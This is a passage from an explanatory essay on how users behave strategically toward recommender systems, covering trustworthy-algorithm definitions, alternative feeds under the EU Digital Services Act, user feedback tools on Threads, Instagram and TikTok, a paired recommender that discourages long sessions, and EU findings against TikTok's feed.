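In the cursor experiments, people who saw only their own current cost ended up near the predicted points, so people can reach an equilibrium without thinking about it. None of the studies in this section tests whether the same happens with a recommender. The songs in the music player never responded to the listener, so the listener was the only player in the game. The TikTok accounts followed scripts and had no payoffs to maximise. The surveys asked users about their actions but did not measure how the platform responded.

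A proper test would need recommendations that adapt to participants over many sessions. Cen and colleagues suggest letting people form their own beliefs about an algorithm through repeated use, which would remove the need for artificial explanations. Researchers would also have to know what each outcome was worth to participants, which they could do by, for example, paying them according to the songs they received.

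To show that users and a recommender have reached an equilibrium, researchers would have to switch some participants to other strategies, and give some a different algorithm, to check that neither side could gain by changing alone. Stable behaviour would not be enough evidence, because behaviour can settle at a fixed point where someone could still do better. On a live service, the algorithm may also change before users have finished adapting to it.

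## Changing the recommender so that the equilibrium is better for users

The first-week effect of changing a recommender can differ from the effect after users have adapted. In the visits game, suppose the platform has settled at *x* = 0.275, where the user makes 7.6 visits a week of 4.75 minutes each, and then lowers *x* to 0.1. In the first week she still makes 7.6 visits, but they last only 3 minutes, so the platform gets 22.8 minutes instead of 36.1. Each visit is now worth 2.6 to her instead of 1.9, so she gradually comes more often, until she settles at 10.4 visits and 31.2 minutes a week. A company that judged the change by its first week would expect to lose 37% of its minutes, but the lasting loss is 14%. Her surplus nearly doubles, from 7.2 to 13.5.

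Other changes work only until users understand them, so they look better at first than they turn out to be. The designs in earlier sections, such as the three remedies of Haupt and colleagues, Shirali's low-effort button and the penalties on preference shifts, face the same test of whether they still work once users understand them.

### When users learn what the platform measures

Cen and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem using the hypothetical case, mentioned earlier, of a platform that tracks scrolling speed because users choose their likes strategically. Once users scroll strategically too, scrolling speed is as unreliable a signal as likes, and users trust the platform less.

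The paper cites studies of TikTok users who changed how they scrolled after learning that it shaped their feed. It also cites a report on Uber drivers who cancelled low-paying rides once they knew the algorithm didn't penalise them for it. The music-player experiment only partly supports this pattern, because participants who were told listening time counted gave fewer likes but didn't clearly change how long they listened.

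One reason may be that users have to give up more to fake time spent on posts than to fake likes. Suppose a user enjoys ten gossip posts a day, each worth 1 to her, and keeping gossip from taking over her feed is worth another 6. If the platform counts likes, she can read the posts without liking them and get both benefits. If it counts time, she has to give up posts worth 10 to gain the 6, so she reads them and her feed fills with gossip. The engineers may conclude that time is an honest signal. But a second user, who enjoys the gossip just as much and values a varied feed at 12, scrolls past the posts, and the platform wrongly records that she dislikes them. Both users are worse off than when the platform counted likes.

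### What makes an algorithm trustworthy

Cen and colleagues propose that platforms remove the reasons for strategic behaviour instead of looking for signals that users can't manipulate. They call an algorithm κ-trustworthy for a user if it meets two conditions:

1. Her long-run payoff from the best strategic rule is no higher than from naive behaviour.
2. Her long-run payoff from naive behaviour is at least κ per item on average.

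Both payoffs are worst cases over the beliefs about her on which the platform might settle.

Whether an algorithm is trustworthy depends on the user. In the earlier film example, a user who likes eight horror films and two comedies gets 0.5 per film by clicking naively and almost 0.8 by ignoring the comedies. The algorithm fails the first condition for her, so it isn't trustworthy at any κ. Another user likes the same eight horror films and no comedies. Naive clicking already gets him the horror feed, so for him the algorithm is trustworthy up to a κ of about 0.79.

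The second condition excludes algorithms that discourage strategic behaviour by being useless. If a service recommends only videos that everyone dislikes, users do best to ignore them all, now and later, so they have no reason to strategise but also get no benefit. The right level of κ depends on the alternatives, since users may move to a rival that guarantees more.

The definition of a trustworthy algorithm doesn't require the user and the platform to want the same things. It also leaves out users' beliefs about the algorithm, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge. A user who wrongly believes that a click will worsen her recommendations may still avoid clicking, so a trustworthy algorithm can collect distorted data until users learn that they can click freely. The definition doesn't address overuse either. It assumes that a naive user does what is best for her at that moment, whereas the users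 in Kleinberg and colleagues' model sometimes keep watching when they would rather stop.

Platforms stand to gain data that remain valid when they change the algorithm. Cen and colleagues concede that this won't persuade every company. A platform may profit a great deal from users' steering, make little use of its data for prediction, or have users who are unlikely to leave. Protecting a user's privacy can also limit what a platform learns and recommends at first. In Cen and colleagues' 2022 example, a user wants to hide her height, and the platform wins her trust by showing only items that reveal nothing about it.

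### Offering several algorithms

People strategise when the gain exceeds the effort of acting against their immediate wishes. A platform could raise the effort, but Cen and colleagues recommend reducing the gain. Their first proposal is to let users choose between algorithms each time they use the service, as Twitter did with its personalised, chronological and trending feeds. They argue for this but don't prove or test it.

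The proposal suits people whose wishes vary, such as the earlier user who sometimes wants comedies and sometimes dramas. Suppose she is in each mood equally often and the service shows her three films each evening. If it recommends only blends of the two genres, she watches none. If it splits its recommendations between the two genres, or if she uses it in only one mood, she watches 1.5 films an evening on average. If she can state her mood, all three films suit her and she watches them all. Because she watches only films that suit her mood, her payoff and the service's both double, and she has no reason to mislead it.

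YouTube now offers something similar. Users describe a feed in their own words, such as long documentaries for the evening, and save it separately. According to Business Today's *YouTube is giving you more control over recommendations with Custom Feeds*, this can keep those interests from influencing the main feed. Some participants in the 2024 survey by Cen and colleagues kept several YouTube accounts for the same purpose. Jagran's *अपनी भाषा में लिखकर तैयार करें मनपसंद फीड* (2026) reports that users can save three feeds, or eight with Premium, and that a feed expires after 30 days without use.

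YouTube launched the feature in the United States on its own initiative, which suggests that it expects separate feeds to be profitable. The feature is less useful to people who want to hide something. Gupta points out in *How to use YouTube’s new AI update to take total control* that an earlier version worked only with search and watch history switched on.

Companies have less reason to offer an alternative that reduces viewing. The EU's Digital Services Act therefore requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to provide at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. A recommender that lists what is popular in the user's country would meet this requirement.

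Such a feed meets the first condition of trustworthiness because nothing the user does changes it. But κ may be low. In the film example, an even mix of all the films is worth 0.5 per film to the user with two favourite comedies. She would do better to stay with the personalised feed and keep ignoring the comedies.

The alternative can still help people who never use it. Suppose the user in the visits game can switch to a feed without profiling, where visits last 2 minutes. She uses whichever feed makes a visit more valuable, and stays with the main feed if they are equal. The platform then has to keep the main feed at least as good as the alternative:

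| Value of a visit to the alternative | *x* in the main feed | Minutes a week | User surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.275 | 36.1 | 7.2 |
| 2.2 | 0.2 | 35.2 | 9.7 |
| 2.6 | 0.1 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 24 | 18 |

In every row, nobody uses the alternative, yet a good alternative more than doubles her surplus. Low uptake may therefore mean that the main feed has improved, that the alternative is poor, or that people don't know about it. To distinguish these cases, regulators need to examine the main feed as well. After a €200 million fine under another law, the Digital Markets Act, Meta agreed to a related measure, offering EU users less personalised advertising from January 2026. dpa-AFX's *EU Acknowledges Meta's Undertaking To Offer EU Users Ad Choice* (2025) reports that the Commission would seek evidence on the measure's impact as well as its uptake.

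The platform gains if the alternative is weak or hard to reach. If the menus and settings take effort worth 0.5 per visit, an alternative worth 2.6 has a net value of only 2.1 to the user. The platform can then raise *x* from 0.1 to 0.225, and her surplus falls from 13.5 to 8.8.

### Letting users say what they want

Cen and colleagues' second proposal is to give users an easy way to tell the platform when its recommendations don't suit them. The platform can learn from these complaints which users its models describe badly and how to improve the models. In the film example, engineers who guessed at a new model made things worse for both the user and the platform. If the user could report her ten favourites, the engineers could add a model that fits her. She could then click naively and get a feed worth about 0.99 per film, and the platform would get almost as many clicks as films shown.

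This works only if giving feedback takes little effort and the platform acts on it. Cen and colleagues add that the tools should be easy to find but not a nuisance, and leave the details to later work.

Several companies introduced such tools in 2025 and 2026:

- On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can publish a post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want more or less of. Since June 2026 they can also do this privately, for one, three or seven days, as Infobae's *Estas redes sociales permiten a los usuarios elegir el contenido que verán* (2026) describes.
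- Instagram shows users the topics it associates with them and lets them adjust the list. The tool covered only short videos in December 2025 and was extended to the rest of the app in June 2026.
- TikTok has had sliders for broad topics since 2024, and in 2025 added filters that also catch synonyms of a blocked word.
- Facebook accepts written requests and reorders the feed during the same session, according to Finance.ua's *Facebook дозволив налаштовувати рекомендації у стрічці за допомогою ШІ*. It combines them with data on behaviour.

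Like the button in Shirali's model, a written request reveals what the user wants but doesn't change the platform's goal. How much the user gains depends on the weight the platform gives the request. PPC Land noted at the launch of Dear Algo that Meta hadn't disclosed this weight.

Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, says that giving people this control is in the company's commercial interest. That is plausible for topics, since someone who asks for rescue dogs and gets them may well stay longer. But when a reporter for Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* asked the tool for posts from people she followed, it found no results. Mosseri argues that friends now post too little in public to fill an interesting feed, and Instagram does have a separate feed for followed accounts. But the tool still lets users choose only the subjects of recommended posts, not reduce their share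 of the feed. In the visits game, this would be like choosing the subject of the tempting items without being able to lower *x*.

The time limits on Threads suit temporary wishes, such as avoiding spoilers for a television series. Someone who wants to avoid diet posts for good has to renew a seven-day request 52 times a year. Social Media Today's *Threads Expands Manual Algorithm Control Option* suggests that Meta prefers people to rely on its own recommendations, and predicts that few will use such tools consistently. It gives no figures, but evidence on older controls is consistent with this prediction. Liu and colleagues found that YouTube's feedback button worked well, but 44% of the people they surveyed didn't know it existed.

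If written requests strongly affect what people are shown, people will also use them to promote things. Threads users can apply someone else's request to their own feed by reposting it. Houghton (2026), in *Forget 'Subscribe'*, already encourages musicians to teach fans to use the new controls on Instagram, Threads and TikTok to extend an artist's reach. Many fans may want more of the artist, but others may ask out of loyalty, and the platform would then have the same difficulty with requests as with likes.

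TikTok and Instagram also let users reset their recommendations. In the film example, this helps someone whose flatmate clicked on a comedy, because that single click permanently ruled out the horror-fan model. But if she behaves the same way after the reset, the platform will reach the same belief again. A reset also doesn't restore her earlier tastes. In the news model of Rossi and colleagues, a reader whose opinion had moved from 0.3 to −0.3 would still click more often on articles against, so the service would probably send her mostly those again. Resets delete data that the platform could use, but it loses little if the user would otherwise have opened a new account.

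### A recommender that discourages long sessions

Better information about what users want doesn't help those who can't stop. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated a recommender with one part that promotes use and another that limits it. They model the interaction as a two-player Markov game, which is a repeated game with a state that changes in response to the players' actions. The state describes whether the user is, for example, in a short session, in a long session or suffering the aftereffects. One player's gain need not be the other's loss, and the recommender can act only in some states.

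The users are simulated learners who combine habit with planning. They value each action at

*β* × planned value + (1 − *β*) × habitual value

In an invented example, opening the app has a habit value of 5 and a planning value of −2, while going for a walk has a habit value of 1 and a planning value of 4. At *β* = 0.3 the totals are 2.9 for the app and 1.9 for the walk, so the user opens the app. At *β* = 0.5 they are 1.5 and 2.5, so she goes for the walk. In the simulation, it is also hard for the user to stop in time, because a short session has, for example, a 50% chance of turning into a long one.

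The first part of the recommender, PutIn, earns 1 when the user accepts a recommendation and loses 1 when she rejects it. The second, PutOut, earns 1 when she avoids content and loses 1 when she uses the service for a long time. Both keep adjusting to her recent behaviour. Livella and colleagues compared this design with a recommender made of two PutIn modules. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user and varied how much of the content was addictive.

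With two PutIn modules, users for whom most content was addictive mainly became addicted, which in the model means they chose short-term rewards too often. Users for whom most content wasn't addictive gradually left. Few users of any type combined moderate use with healthy activities.

PutIn and PutOut together produced less addiction and more moderate use, but over time many users stopped using the service. The balance was more stable when PutIn learned slowly, because PutOut had time to adapt. A "paired-trained" version, in which both modules learned from every interaction, improved the balance further. It substantially reduced addiction across user types and still worked when the number of content options rose from 4 to 16.

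The departures are a problem for the platform, but not necessarily for the users. In this model, "healthy" users follow the best long-term policy, which for some of them is to leave. A design that keeps people in moderate use may therefore be a compromise with the platform's interests.

The paper claims that the paired design doesn't sacrifice engagement, but its three pages give no engagement figures and describe the other results only in words. The baseline was also a deliberately aggressive recommender. Since all the users are simulated, the results show that the design can work on people who learn as the model assumes, but not that it would work on real users.

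An engagement-funded company might still want a module like PutOut if it had made its feed too tempting. In the visits game, a platform at *x* = 0.5 gets 28 minutes a week. It would get more at any *x* between 0.05 and 0.5, so it could improve the feed considerably and still gain minutes. A platform already at 0.275 would lose minutes if it lowered *x* any further.

TikTok's existing screen-time tools are much weaker than PutOut. In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that they don't work, partly because the warnings are "easy to dismiss" (Euronews, 2026). The limits that reduced use in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were harder to ignore, because they blocked the app. The Commission suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, adapt its recommender and introduce effective breaks, including at night. If breaks apply to everyone, some users may switch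 to another app when a break begins, and their total screen time would then fall by less than their recorded time on TikTok.

### Forbidding the use of viewing time

On 6 November 2026 the Commission published further preliminary findings, this time on TikTok's main feed. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports that, according to the Commission, the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of users' stated wishes to see less of something. Among other changes, the Commission suggested that TikTok give more weight to explicit preferences and stop using viewing time to choose videos. Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it already gives users direct control.

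The Commission thinks the "Not Interested" button may not be enough to change the feed. In the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, the button clearly had some effect, but accounts that pressed it every time still got 9 or 10 cooking videos in every 200. That may be a minor annoyance, but the same number of extreme dieting videos may be a serious problem for a user with an eating disorder.

If TikTok stopped using viewing time, the reader who enjoys gossip could read it and still ask for less of it. Users who want to steer the feed would gain most, because they would no longer have to give up things they like. Users who never state a preference might get worse recommendations, since the platform would know less about them. People would also have more reason to exaggerate their requests.

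TikTok is unlikely to make this change unless it is forced to, because it earns money from the time people spend. Even if it complied, its engineers would have a reason to look for other signals that predict viewing time, such as how soon someone reopens the app, and users might then learn to manipulate those. Changing the algorithm's inputs also leaves the engagement-based business model in place. A senior official acknowledged that the EU was targeting that model, according to The Straits Times' *EU tells TikTok to change ‘harmful’ For You feed*.

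A fine changes the platform's payoff directly. Under the Digital Services Act, it can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Suppose the platform in the visits game earns revenue in proportion to minutes, and that after two years of non-compliance it is certain to receive the maximum fine and has to comply from then on. Lowering *x* from 0.275 to 0.2 costs it 2.5% of its revenue a year, or 5% of a year's revenue over the two years. This is less than the fine, so it does better to comply at once. Lowering *x* to 0.1 would cost it about 27% of a year's revenue over the two years, so it would rather pay the fine.

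The threat is stronger if the platform has to change its feed only in Europe, because the fine depends on worldwide turnover. If a quarter of its revenue comes from the EU, the platform does better to comply even with a limit of *x* = 0.12, which would raise a European user's surplus from 7.2 to 12.7. But a fine is rarely so certain or prompt. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok more than two years before the November findings, which are still preliminary. The Commission would also have to detect changes in the feed that users can hardly notice.
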